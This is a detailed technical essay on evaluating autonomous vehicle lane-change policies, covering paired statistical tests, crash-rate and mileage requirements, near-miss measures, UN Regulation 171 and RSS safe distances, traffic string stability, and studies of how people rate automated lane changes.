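A tester can learn more from the same number of episodes by running both policies through identical scenarios. Only the scenarios that one policy passes and the other fails help to rank them. If the policies are equally good, each has a 50% chance of being the one that passes in such a scenario.

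Suppose policy A collides in 12 of 100 scenarios and policy B collides in five of the same 100. If A also collides in all five of those, the outcomes differ in seven scenarios, and only A collides in each. Seven fair coin flips would give a split that one-sided only 1.6% of the time. If the two policies never collide in the same scenario, the outcomes differ in 17 scenarios, 12 where only A collides and five where only B does. This is much weaker evidence that B is safer, because 17 coin flips would give a split at least that uneven 14% of the time. The collision rates are the same in both cases, so a report should also include the number of scenarios in which only A collided and the number in which only B did.

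Anvar and colleagues could have made this comparison, since they used the episode number as the random seed for every driver. They published only averages, but these are enough to decide both cases. For 89% and 91%, the strongest possible evidence of a difference is two disagreements that both favour the same driver, which would happen by chance half the time. For 79% and 94%, the weakest possible evidence is 21 disagreements favouring one driver and six favouring the other, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only 0.6% of the time.

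In a larger example, *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) tests whether a policy drives better when its input includes a prediction of how soon it will next crash or leave the road. Keswani and Bhattacharyya trained policies with and without the prediction, using five learning algorithms on each of two sets of recorded traffic, from Waymo and nuPlan. Both versions then drove the same 1,000 unseen scenarios.

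They compared the versions with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which subtracts one version's result from the other's in each scenario, ranks the non-zero differences by size, and checks whether gains and losses balance. For success or failure, all non-zero differences are the same size, so the test compares how many disagreements favor each version. For their safety cost, which adds points for crashing or leaving the road, larger differences count for more.

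When the policies drove in the kind of traffic they had trained in, seven of the ten differences in success rate were statistically significant, but only four of those were gains. With an algorithm called PPO-Lagrangian, the prediction raised success from 81% to 90% on the Waymo scenarios but lowered it from 72% to 66% on nuPlan. With another algorithm, CPO, success on Waymo fell from 88% to 82%.

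The reported effect sizes also need checking. Keswani and Bhattacharyya give 0.85 for the rise from 81% to 90%, calculated as $|z|/\sqrt{n}$, where $z$ is the test statistic and $n$ is the number of pairs. The net gain was about 90 of 1,000 scenarios, so $z$ can be at most about $\sqrt{90}$, or 9.5, and the effect size at most about 0.3. The published figure presumably excludes scenarios where both versions did equally well, and so overstates the benefit across all 1,000.

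They also did not correct for running many tests. Their two main tables contain 40 comparisons, and about two of these would look significant by chance even if the prediction had no effect. Chance is an unlikely explanation for a gain as large as nine points. A more serious limit is that the test pairs results by scenario rather than by training run. They trained with four seeds, but the test shows only that the trained policies differ, so the gain might not appear again after retraining.

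### Rates per lane change and per kilometre

Testers can compare studies with different episode lengths by converting the results into rates per lane change or per kilometre. The trained policy with the 89% collision-free rate had 11 collisions in 100 episodes and averaged 4.47 lane changes per episode. That is one collision per 41 lane changes, or 2.5%. The rate of collisions during lane changes may be lower, because some may have happened while the vehicle was keeping its lane. The rate can't be calculated for Gemma3-12B, because it never changed lanes.

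The tester calculates a rate per kilometre by dividing the number of collisions by the distance driven. Anvar and colleagues don't state the length of their episodes. If it was the standard 40 s, the trained policy, with an average speed of 26.8 m/s, drove at most 107 km in total and averaged at least one collision per 10 km.

Rates also build up over a journey. A policy that fails in 1% of lane changes sounds fairly reliable, but over a trip with ten lane changes its chance of at least one failure is

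$$1 - 0.99^{10} = 9.6\%$$

if the lane changes are independent.

Many scenarios can also add up to very little driving. The Waymo scenarios that Keswani and Bhattacharyya sampled for training average 130 m in length. If the test scenarios are similar, 1,000 of them cover about 130 km. Even a test with no collisions would only show that the policy's collision rate is at most one per 43 km.

### How far a vehicle must drive to demonstrate safety

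Human drivers set a demanding standard because they rarely crash. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 deaths and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles driven, or one reported crash per 850,000 km. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles autonomous vehicles would have to drive on real roads to show with 95% confidence that they match these rates.

| What the driving should show | Deaths | Reported crashes |
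|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The vehicles' own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion miles | 51 million miles |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion miles | 65 million miles |

The top row again uses the 3/$n$ rule. Dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives 275 million miles, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The middle row uses the margin of error on a count of $x$ events, which is about $1.96/\sqrt{x}$ of the count, so a margin of 20% requires 96 deaths. The same fleet would take about 500 years to drive the distance in the bottom row. If the vehicles were only 5% safer than people, that distance would rise to 215 billion miles.

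Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries before vehicles go on sale. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates like theirs rely on a normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection applies to their estimate of five billion miles for an even chance of detecting a 20% improvement, but an exact calculation raises this to about 6.4 billion, which strengthens their argument. The 275 million miles are unaffected because they come from an exact formula. Kalra and Paddock also treat the human death rate as fixed, although it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. Allowing for such changes would require still more driving.

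Simulation makes it practical to cover these distances. A thousand copies of a simulator, each running at ten times real time, would take about 46 days to cover 275 million miles at 25 miles per hour, and the tester could repeat the run after every retraining. Importance sampling can reduce the number of trials needed by simulating dangerous situations more often and then correcting the results for their higher frequency.

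However, more simulated driving reduces only the uncertainty due to chance, and the simulator may be wrong. Kalra and Paddock list simulation among the methods that could supplement road tests, but expect some uncertainty to remain. In *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, testimony to the US Congress, Kalra (2017) called for rigorous and independent validation of new test methods. Suppose that in one of every 100,000 real lane changes, the follower speeds up to close the gap and causes a crash, but no simulated driver ever does this. Three million simulated lane changes without a failure would put the upper limit at one failure in a million, but the real rate would be at least ten times that.

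## Measure the space left and the braking forced on others

A policy may complete 1,000 lane changes without a crash. In some of them, the follower in the target lane may never have braked, and in others it may have stopped just short of the ego vehicle. Near-miss measures can distinguish these cases, which a collision count records identically. Near misses are also far more common than crashes, so a tester needs fewer trials to compare two policies. However, there are many such measures, and they often give conflicting results.

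### Four ways to measure a near miss

Two of the four common measures are the lowest TTC and the highest required deceleration after the ego vehicle enters the target lane. The other two are the follower's actual braking and post-encroachment time (PET), the time between one vehicle leaving a patch of road and the next one arriving there. At steady speeds, PET equals the gap divided by the follower's speed.

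| Measure | What it detects | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum TTC | A follower closing fast on a short gap | Infinite at equal speeds or when the gap is growing, however short the gap |
| PET | Two vehicles passing the same place within a short time | Ignores closing speed, and looks comfortable if the follower braked hard to keep its distance |
| Required deceleration | A closing speed too high for the gap | Zero whenever the TTC is infinite, and assumes an instant reaction |
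| Actual braking | The burden on the follower | Depends on the driver or driver model, and may have another cause |

PET detects the tailgating that TTC and required deceleration miss. At 28 m/s, a 5 m gap gives a PET of 0.18 s, which is much too short for the follower to react if anything goes wrong.

TTC and required deceleration don't apply when the car ahead is faster, which is common in ordinary driving. Del Re and Olaverri-Monreal (2022), in *Implementation of Road Safety Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, studied 1,546 lane changes that followed an overtaking manoeuvre on German motorways, and the car ahead was faster in all of them. They used time headway and PICUD (the potential index for collision with urgent deceleration) instead. Time headway is the gap divided by the follower's speed, so it equals PET at steady speeds. PICUD is the gap that would remain if both cars braked to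 a stop at 3.3 m/s², with the follower reacting one second late.

When the faster car moved in front of the slower one, the time headway averaged 0.62 s, well under the usual limit of about 1 s. PICUD averaged 50 m, and only values of zero or less count as dangerous. The average lane change was therefore risky by time headway but very safe by PICUD. PICUD is higher when the leader is faster, because a faster car needs more road to stop. That is sensible if the leader brakes normally, but less so if it hits something.

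PET was designed for crossing paths, where there is one obvious patch of road at which to measure it. After a lane change, the two vehicles continue to share a lane, so the tester has to choose the patch, such as the place where the ego vehicle first crossed the lane line.

Actual braking is the most direct measure of how a lane change affects the follower, but the follower may have been about to brake anyway. In a simulator, the tester can rerun the episode from the same moment with the ego vehicle staying in its lane, then subtract the follower's braking in that run from its braking in the original. The comparison should also include sideways movement, since a follower that swerves into another lane may hardly brake.

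### The distance in UN Regulation 171

Regulation 171 applies to driver assistance systems that steer and change lanes while a human supervises. It isn't a standard for driverless cars, but it does put an official limit on the braking that a lane change may force on others. The original text, published on EUR-Lex, contains no formula. It requires that an approaching vehicle should not have to brake harder than 3 m/s² to stay at least as far back as the ego vehicle travels in one second. Mattas, Vass and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes*, write this as a critical distance:

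$$(v_r - v_e)\times 1.4 + \frac{(v_r - v_e)^2}{2\times 3} + v_e\times 1$$

Here $v_r$ is the follower's speed and $v_e$ the ego vehicle's, both in m/s. The first term is how much the gap shrinks in the 1.4 s before the follower brakes, and the second is how much it shrinks during the braking. The third is the gap that must remain, which is the distance the ego vehicle travels in one second. With the follower at 33 m/s and the ego vehicle at 28 m/s, the terms are 7, 4.2 and 28 m, which add up to about 39 m.

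The regulation allows the follower to begin braking after 0.4 s instead of 1.4 s if the ego vehicle has detected the follower's full width for at least a second before the manoeuvre starts. The distance then falls to about 34 m. The amended version in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) adds that braking must start no earlier than 1.4 s after the ego vehicle begins to move sideways. In the UN rules, the manoeuvre starts only when a front tyre touches the lane marking. If the ego vehicle moves sideways for half a second before it reaches the line, the follower therefore starts braking 0.9 s after the manoeuvre begins, and the distance is about 37 m. A report that uses the regulation should state the version and the reaction time.

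The formula is meant for a follower that is catching up, but code can easily apply it to slower followers too, which causes two errors. If the follower is 5 m/s slower than the ego vehicle, the formula gives 25 m, although the rule requires at least 28 m. If it is 20 m/s slower, the squared term dominates and the formula gives 67 m, which is far too long. Setting the speed difference to zero for slower followers fixes both errors.

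The second mistake is to assume that a lane is safe because the system detects no follower. The system must instead assume that a follower is at the rear edge of its detection range, travelling at the speed limit or 130 km/h, whichever is lower. On a road with a 130 km/h limit, an ego vehicle travelling behind a truck at 22 m/s would need to detect vehicles about 61 m behind it, even with the shorter reaction time. A simulated policy that observes vehicles only within 50 m could not meet this requirement.

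Lane changes should also often force less braking than the 3 m/s² limit allows. Under the amended rules, when the system proposes a lane change and the driver confirms it, the system must try not to make a follower brake unreasonably, especially when the change isn't urgent, as in overtaking. The rules allow more braking when a lane is ending or traffic in the target lane is dense. An evaluator can similarly apply the full limit to mandatory changes and a much lower one, perhaps 0.5 m/s², to discretionary ones.

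Some in the industry consider distances like this too strict. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2020) describes a proposal to amend the older Regulation 79 on the grounds that its formula ignored the dynamic behaviour of vehicles and required gaps that are not usually available in some traffic. The objection has some merit, because a policy that always waits for 39 m in dense traffic may miss its exit. An April 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would allow alternative strategies for lane changes at lower speeds under Regulation 171.

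### Responsibility-sensitive safety

The Regulation 171 distance assumes that the ego vehicle does not brake unexpectedly after changing lanes, but responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) makes no such assumption. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) introduced RSS as a mathematical version of the legal duty of care, with rules such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly. If every road user followed its rules, there would be no collisions.

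The safe longitudinal distance is the gap that a follower needs if the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can:

$$v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_e^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

or zero if the result is negative. During its response time $\rho$, the follower may still be accelerating at up to $a$. It then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder, while the vehicle ahead brakes at up to $b_{\max}$. The first three terms are the follower's stopping distance in the worst case, and the last is the stopping distance of the vehicle ahead.

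The 2017 paper leaves the values to discussions with regulators, so researchers choose their own. For motorways, *SafeCast* (2025) uses a response time of 0.8 s and estimates the acceleration and braking limits from the vehicles' recorded movements. Take 0.8 s, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and a hardest braking of 8 m/s² for the vehicle ahead. With the follower at 33 m/s and the ego vehicle at 28 m/s, the safe distance is then:

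| Braking the follower is sure to apply ($b_{\min}$) | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 128 m |
| 6 m/s² | 78 m |
| 8 m/s² | 53 m |

Changing one parameter more than doubles the result, and even the lowest figure is well above 39 m. A policy that required 128 m would need a gap of nearly four seconds behind the car, which is rare on busy motorways. The 2017 paper warns against caution that blocks traffic, and gives the example of a car that changes lanes only if nobody else has to adapt.

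Still, RSS covers a real risk. Suppose the ego vehicle moves in 39 m ahead of the follower and immediately makes an emergency stop at 8 m/s². A follower that reacts after 0.8 s and brakes just as hard needs a gap of 45 m, so it hits the ego vehicle. With the 1.4 s reaction time of Regulation 171, it needs 65 m.

RSS also defines a safe lateral distance, because two cars side by side in their own lanes are close together without being in danger. It is a margin $\mu$ for small sideways wobbles plus the distance that each car could move towards the other before stopping its sideways movement. For each car that distance is

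$$u\rho + \tfrac12 a_{\text{lat}}\rho^2 + \frac{(u + a_{\text{lat}}\rho)^2}{2b_{\text{lat}}}$$

where $u$ is its sideways speed towards the other car, and $a_{\text{lat}}$ and $b_{\text{lat}}$ are its sideways acceleration and braking. *SafeCast* sets the margin to 1 m on motorways. Suppose $a_{\text{lat}}$ is 0.2 m/s² and $b_{\text{lat}}$ is 0.8 m/s². While both cars keep to their lanes, they need 1.2 m between them. Two cars 1.8 m wide in the middle of 3.5 m lanes have 1.7 m, so they are safe. Once the ego vehicle is moving over at 1 m/s, the requirement rises to 2.8 m and the cars no longer meet it.

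*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains that a situation counts as dangerous only when the longitudinal and lateral distances are both too short, and that the required response depends on which limit the vehicles broke last. Before a lane change, the follower is often already too close longitudinally, which is harmless while the cars are in separate lanes. The ego vehicle then creates the danger by moving sideways, so the required response is to stop that movement. In the example with a 39 m gap, the ego vehicle would have to abandon a lane change that Regulation 171 allows.

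A brief violation matters less than a long one, so *Parameterisation of lane-change scenarios from real-world data* (2022) treats a scenario as risky if the gap stays below the RSS distance for a long time. In one of its examples, lowering the speeds by 2 m/s turned a fairly safe lane change into a risky one. Duration is worth recording for any of these measures, because a minimum doesn't show how long the danger lasted.

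The next table shows seven measures of the same lane change, in which the follower travels at 33 m/s, the ego vehicle travels at 28 m/s and the gap is 39.2 m. The limits come from different sources. For example, the TTC limit of 1.8 s is from Alizadeh and colleagues, and the limit of 4 m/s² is from MOBIL.

| Measure | Result | Limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 7.8 s | at least 1.8 s | Pass |
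| Time headway | 1.2 s | at least 1 s | Pass |
| Required deceleration | 0.3 m/s² | at most 3 m/s² | Pass |
| Regulation 171 distance | 39.2 m | at least 39.2 m | Just passes |
| PICUD | −40 m | above 0 m | Fail |
| RSS longitudinal distance | 39.2 m | at least 53 m to 128 m | Fail |
| Braking by a "normal" IDM follower | 9.2 m/s² | at most 4 m/s² | Fail |

PICUD and RSS fail the lane change because they allow for the possibility that the ego vehicle brakes. The follower, simulated with IDM, brakes hard to restore its desired gap, which is 101 m here. A tester who chose the measure after seeing the results could get almost any verdict, so testers should choose the measure, its settings and its limit before the first run.

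### Grading how hard a cut-in is

A single pass/fail limit discards much of the information about how hard the follower brakes. With a limit of 3 m/s², braking at 2.9 m/s² passes and 3.1 m/s² fails, although the two are nearly the same. A scale with several grades keeps more of this information. Mattas and colleagues sort the follower's actual braking into three bands: no real braking (up to 0.5 m/s²), calm braking (between 0.5 and 3 m/s²) and hard braking (above 3 m/s²). They class braking above 3 m/s² as hard because it is uncommon on motorways.

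They also use the Fuzzy Safety Model, which simulates how an attentive human driver would respond to the cut-in and rates how hard the cut-in is for that driver to handle. An easy case needs little response. A medium case requires moderate braking to restore a safe distance, and in a hard case only strong braking avoids a crash. The model is "fuzzy" because it treats danger as rising gradually as the gap shrinks, with no sharp boundary between safe and unsafe. The simulated driver brakes harder as the danger rises. The model's original purpose was to distinguish cut-ins where a driver could have avoided a crash from those where no driver could.

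The model suits simulation well because it grades every lane change against the same hypothetical driver, so two teams can compare grades even if they use different background traffic. But that driver is always attentive, so a cut-in graded "easy" may be dangerous if the real follower is looking at a phone. The model can also be too strict. Mattas and colleagues found that followers on a real motorway braked less than the grades implied, since drivers tend to accept a short gap for a while after a cut-in.

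None of these grades shows whether the need for the lane change justified the disruption it caused. Lee, Olsen and Wierwille (2004) used two scales that help judge this in a study of US commuters' everyday driving. The four-level urgency scale describes how soon the driver needed to leave the lane, for instance because of a slow vehicle ahead. The seven-level severity scale describes the conflict with vehicles in the target lane, from nobody in the way to physical contact.

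The severity and urgency scores are most useful together. A severe lane change may be defensible when the ego vehicle's lane is blocked, but the same cut-in to save three seconds is bad driving. A policy that makes severe lane changes mainly when urgency is low is making poor decisions, even if its average severity looks acceptable. The evaluator should not excuse a severe lane change if the policy created the urgency itself, for example by not preparing for an exit until the last 100 m.

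### Fewest unsafe lane changes, but not fewest collisions

A near-miss rate and a collision count can rank policies differently, as Ran, Liang and Liu (2025) show in *A safe lane-changing strategy for autonomous vehicles based on deep Q-networks*. They trained a policy in SUMO on a five-lane motorway and compared it with two other learned models and with LC2013, SUMO's built-in lane-change model. Their figures cover 600 training episodes.

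| Model | Unsafe lane changes | Collisions | Average duration of a lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LC2013 | 37.89% | 115 | 8.3 s |
| LCD | 12.91% | 41 | 3.4 s |
| BRL-RPF | 9.8% | 40 | 6.7 s |
| Ran and colleagues' model | 9.4% | 43 | 2.7 s |

The proposed model has the lowest rate of unsafe lane changes but collided more often than the other two learned models. Its 43 collisions against BRL-RPF's 40 are no evidence that it is more dangerous, because two models equally likely to crash would split 83 collisions at least this unevenly more than 80% of the time. The sounder conclusion is that the unsafe rate doesn't show which of the three learned models crash more often, since LCD's unsafe rate is about a third higher than the others' and it had practically the same number of collisions.

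The definition of "unsafe" probably explains part of this. A lane change counts as unsafe if the ego vehicle ends up less than one second behind its new leader. Cutting in just ahead of a follower doesn't count, even though the follower is the person a bad lane change is most likely to endanger. The policy couldn't have learned to avoid cutting in either, because its 14 inputs describe the vehicles ahead in three lanes and the general traffic, but no vehicle behind.

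Training also rewarded the policy for doing well on this measure. It lost 5 points for each unsafe lane change and gained 2 for each safe one. A policy trained this way can lower its rate of unsafe lane changes by adding many harmless ones. If one policy makes 1,000 lane changes, 9.8% of them unsafe, and another makes 2,000, 9.4% of them unsafe, the second has the better rate but nearly twice as many unsafe changes (188 against 98). Ran and colleagues kept the reward for safe changes small because they saw the danger of making it too generous, but they don't report how many lane changes each model made.

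They treat a quicker lane change as a better one, which is also doubtful. To move 3.2 m sideways (SUMO's default lane width) in 2.7 s, a car must reach a lateral acceleration of at least 1.8 m/s². Regulation 171 requires systems to avoid adding more than 1.5 m/s² to the lateral acceleration caused by the road's curve. A quick lane change also gives the follower less time to notice it.

Learning policies try random actions during training, so collisions over 600 training episodes are a poor guide to how the finished policy drives. LC2013 doesn't learn and normally causes very few collisions in SUMO, so its 115 collisions may reflect how the simulator was set up or what it counted as a collision.

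### How far near misses predict crashes

Large differences in the unsafe rate did accompany large differences in collisions in that study. When Ran and colleagues added the safety terms to their reward, the unsafe rate fell from about 60% to 10% and collisions fell from 168 to 43. LC2013 was also worst on both measures. A five-sixths fall in the near-miss rate is good evidence of improvement, but a difference of half a percentage point is very weak evidence.

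Del Re and Olaverri-Monreal report that road engineers have successfully estimated accident rates from near-miss measures with tested thresholds. That work concerns human drivers, whose habits change slowly. A single retraining can completely change how a learned policy drives, which can also change its ratio of near misses to crashes.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* is more sceptical, arguing that the link between "almost an accident" and an accident probably does not hold in difficult, rare cases. This seems right for crashes whose causes do not also produce near misses. Suppose a policy keeps generous gaps to every vehicle it detects, but fails to detect one motorcycle in 10,000. Its near-miss record would be excellent until it moved into a motorcycle it had not detected. Near misses are better at predicting crashes caused by ordinary misjudgement, such as accepting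 gaps that are slightly too short.

The same limit applies to extreme value analysis, a statistical method that fits a curve to the closest calls and extrapolates to the point of contact. It can estimate a crash rate from a test without crashes, but only if crashes are more extreme outcomes of the same process that produces the close calls.

Simulation makes it practical to check whether a near-miss measure predicts collisions, because simulated crashes hurt no one. The tester can run an early, worse version of the policy, or raise the traffic density until collisions become common, and then calculate what share of the collisions followed a lane change that the measure had flagged. A limit that flags 90 of 100 collisions and only 2% of the uneventful lane changes is useful. If it flags only 30 of the collisions, most crashes have some other cause, and a good near-miss score is weak evidence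 that the policy is safe. The finished policy may crash for different reasons than the early one, so this check is better at identifying bad measures than at confirming good ones.

### Many small braking events

A lane change that makes the follower brake at 0.8 m/s² would pass nearly every test described so far. But Mattas and colleagues point out that even calm braking disturbs the traffic, and that in nearly congested conditions the disturbance travels backwards and often grows. If every driver slows down a little more than the one ahead, a small dip in speed becomes a wave. For example, if each drop in speed is 5% larger than the last, a dip of 1 m/s becomes 2.7 m/s after 20 vehicles and 7 m/s after 40. If each drop is 5% smaller, the dip shrinks to about 0.4 m/s after 20 vehicles, which is too small to notice.

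Traffic engineers call traffic string stable when a disturbance does not grow as it passes from each vehicle to the one behind. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2024), one aim of the 2025 amendments to Regulation 171 is to maintain string stability. The policy under test determines only how often and how much the ego vehicle disturbs the lane, since whether the disturbance grows depends on the drivers behind.

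Measures taken one lane change at a time can't capture the effect, because the delay falls on vehicles far behind the first follower. A better measure is the total time that all upstream vehicles lose, compared with the same traffic when the ego vehicle stays in its lane. Suppose a discretionary change saves the ego vehicle three seconds and delays each of 20 followers by half a second. The traffic as a whole loses a net seven seconds, although no single driver is delayed much. MOBIL would miss this even with a politeness factor of 1, since it counts only the two nearest followers.

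The result depends heavily on the background traffic. Replayed vehicles lose no time, and the settings of IDM vehicles determine whether a wave grows or dies out. The tester should therefore first check that the simulated traffic can produce realistic waves without the ego vehicle. One ego vehicle among 2,000 cars will hardly affect the flow, so to learn how a whole fleet would affect it, the tester must have the policy drive a larger share of the traffic, such as 5% and then 20%.

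## Ask people whether the lane changes are acceptable

A lane change can pass most tests of gaps and braking and still upset someone. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 120 km/h (33 m/s) and moves right, 7.5 m ahead of a truck doing 25 m/s. The gap grows by 8 m every second, so the TTC is infinite and the required deceleration is zero. The passenger in the ego vehicle may not notice anything wrong, but the truck driver now has a car 0.3 s ahead. Whether the lane change is acceptable depends on what both people think of it, which a simulator can't calculate.

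The passenger and the truck driver also judge the lane change on different grounds. The passenger feels the acceleration, wants to arrive on time and chose to get in, while the truck driver gains nothing from the lane change and had no say in it. Experts quoted in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) say that anxious passengers may override the system and that other road users find it easier to interpret a vehicle that drives smoothly.

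A person's sense of risk depends on more than the probability of a collision. In *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving* (2025), people rated videos of real automated driving, and their risk ratings depended mainly on how dangerous an accident would be (a regression weight of 0.77) and less on how likely it seemed (0.30). A lane change close to a truck may therefore feel riskier than one equally close to a small car.

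### Ways to collect opinions

The cheapest method is to show people videos filmed from inside the vehicle and have them press a key whenever they disagree with the driving. Hundreds of people can do this at home. The timing of the presses shows which lane changes they disliked, but not why, and a video leaves out the forces a passenger would feel.

A single overall rating, such as how safe a drive was from 1 to 5, does not show how the risk changed during the drive. In *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 141,628 ratings from 2,164 people. The participants watched short clips of motorway merges and lane changes as if they were using the automated vehicle, and rated the most dangerous moment in each clip. Two clips could receive the same rating even if the risk stayed high for much longer in one of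 them.

To recover this detail, He and colleagues estimated a curve of perceived risk for each event. They built each curve from bumps that rise quickly and fall slowly, placed the bumps at scripted moments such as the start of a lane change, and fitted their heights to the ratings. They checked the method on 25 people in a driving simulator, who rated risk continuously with a handset. The reconstructed curves were typically off by about 0.3 points on a scale of 0 to 10. But the researchers took the clip ratings for this check from the same handset ratings, so it shows that the method can fill in a curve from its peaks but doesn't test whether people watching at home judge risk as people in a simulator do.

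Sensors are a poor replacement for asking people how safe they feel. In the same simulator study, pupils widened about 0.4 s before perceived risk rose, and heart rate followed about 2.5 s after it. But over nine events, neither signal's peak correlated statistically significantly with the peak of perceived risk. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) reports that the method did not detect participants' discomfort, even though their continuous comfort ratings differed clearly between a calm and a dynamic driving style.

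A simulator can also put someone in the following car, and a moving platform can reproduce some of the acceleration. Road rides have real motion and real consequences, but a tester can't repeat the same cut-in for every passenger or safely stage a bad one. Ratings from a first ride may also understate later acceptance. Van den Haak cites a German study in which professional drivers became more accepting of truck platooning after trying it in real traffic.

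With any method, the tester has to decide when each clip ends. In the study of micro accidents, viewers gave an average riskiness rating of 4.01 to videos that stopped 0.4 s before the accident and 4.61 to the full versions. The driving up to that point was identical. To compare two policies fairly, the tester should therefore stop all clips at the same stage of the manoeuvre.

### The Delft experiment

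In 2021, Van den Haak ran an early study at Delft University of Technology of what potential passengers think of learned lane changes. He trained a small neural network with PPO on a simulated three-lane motorway and compared it with MOBIL. Neither collided in about 83 hours of test driving each, so collision counts could not distinguish them. In the densest traffic, the learned agent averaged 89% of its desired speed with 5.2 lane changes per episode, while MOBIL averaged 80% with 12.7.

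He then recorded 60 one-minute videos of each agent from the driver's seat, half in clear evening light and half in mist. Each of 1,085 people watched 32 of the 120 videos. They were told to press a key whenever the car made a lane change it shouldn't have or failed to make one it should have. After each video they rated how efficient, safe, human-like and reliable the driving was, from 1 to 5.

| | Learned agent | MOBIL |
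|---|---|---|
| Objections per video | 3.72 | 5.09 |
| Efficient | 4.12 | 3.87 |
| Safe | 4.05 | 3.84 |
| Human-like | 4.12 | 3.93 |
| Reliable | 4.09 | 3.87 |
| Lane changes in the videos | 102 | 132 |
| Lane changes that entered close to a vehicle | 1 | 40 |

Viewers preferred the learned agent on every measure. With so many viewers, even a tiny difference would be statistically significant, including one caused by which minutes of driving they happened to see. Averaged by video, the objections were 3.18 for the learned agent and 4.36 for the alternative. If each video counts as one trial, the 95% interval for the difference is about 0.7 to 1.7, so the preference is unlikely to come from a lucky choice of videos. However, all 60 videos of the learned agent show a single trained network.

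The number of objections also depends on the number of lane changes. MOBIL changed lanes 2.2 times per video and the learned agent 1.7 times, so they drew about 2.3 and 2.2 objections per lane change. These rates are crude because people sometimes pressed the key while the car was keeping its lane, but they suggest that MOBIL drew more objections largely because it changed lanes more often.

Mist affected the safety ratings about as much as the choice of agent. It lowered the learned agent's rating from 4.18 to 3.92, about the same as MOBIL's 3.90 in clear weather. Neither agent took visibility into account, so viewers were probably reacting to a car that drove the same way in mist as in clear weather. Ratings of two agents are comparable only if people saw both in the same conditions.

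### What viewers objected to

Van den Haak checked what the car was doing when objections rose sharply. MOBIL often changed lanes and returned a few seconds later. It also moved right behind a slow vehicle when it could have overtaken on the left, and then either got stuck or overtook on the right. It sometimes cut in on vehicles when moving to the right, and sometimes hesitated before overtaking. The learned agent switched back and forth between lanes in only two videos, which drew more objections than any of its other videos. Some viewers also disliked it returning to the right when there was plenty of room.

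The 40 close entries, which were much like the example with the truck, show how far acceptability can differ from measured risk. They reached level 5 on the seven-level severity scale, meaning a vehicle was almost alongside in the target lane. All were moves to the right, nearly all were at 120 km/h, and most had a minimum TTC of at least 5.5 s. Even so, at least a fifth of the viewers usually pressed the key during a close entry.

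Across all of MOBIL's lane changes, the share of viewers who objected correlated with severity (0.38) but not significantly with the TTC-based danger level (−0.12). The true link with severity may be stronger, because the analysis counted only presses during the 2.5 s manoeuvre and missed those from slower viewers. The learned agent's results showed no correlation, but 97 of its 102 lane changes had the lowest severity, so there was very little variation in severity to correlate with objections.

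### Why the Delft result is limited

The result applies to a version of MOBIL that van den Haak retuned by hand. With settings close to the usual ones, MOBIL often changed lanes more than 22 times in 200 s and caused several collisions. He tightened the limit on the follower's braking from about 4 m/s² to 2.6 m/s² and raised the minimum gain required for a lane change. This was fairer than using a baseline that crashed, but more tuning might have improved MOBIL further. A minimum time between lane changes and a ban on overtaking on the right would have removed two of the main complaints.

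The learned agent, by contrast, was trained with a reward similar to the viewers' instructions. Viewers were told that the left lane was only for overtaking, and the agent's reward penalised unnecessary driving on the left, overtaking on the right and cutting in. Viewers who followed the instructions were therefore partly checking whether the training had worked.

Viewers could not feel the lane changes either. Both agents moved 3.5 m sideways in 2.5 s along a smooth curve, which requires a peak lateral acceleration of

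$$5.77 \times \frac{3.5}{2.5^2} = 3.2 \text{ m/s}^2$$

where 5.77 is a constant for that type of curve. This is more than twice the 1.5 m/s² that Regulation 171 allows a lane change to add. Passengers in a real car might have rated both agents much lower.

The participants were not typical of any one country's drivers. They came from 69 countries, but 478 of them (44%) were from Venezuela, and customs such as overtaking on the right vary from place to place. Each received US$0.25 for a task that took an hour on average, so they had little incentive to concentrate. Van den Haak removed 288 of the original 1,373 participants, many for not completing the task properly, but this would not have caught everyone who pressed at random.

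The four ratings also measure almost the same thing. Their pairwise correlations were between 0.84 and 0.97 across people and at least 0.97 across videos. Someone who liked a drive tended to rate it highly on all four, so the four significant differences are closer to one finding than four.

Key presses gave more independent information, but mainly about the driving. Videos with more presses had clearly lower ratings, with correlations between −0.82 and −0.85 across videos, but across people the correlations were only about −0.1. Some people press a key at the slightest doubt and still approve of the car, so a person's number of presses is a poor guide to whether they would accept it.

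### What drivers outside the vehicle notice

All of the Delft viewers sat in the ego vehicle, and few other studies ask anyone outside it. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) point out that researchers mostly test controllers designed to interact with human drivers without any human drivers taking part. They put 20 people, in pairs, into a virtual-reality simulator with a motorway lane and a slip road. The other car was automated in half of the trials, but the researchers told participants that the other person was always driving it, which kept opinions of automated cars from affecting the answers.

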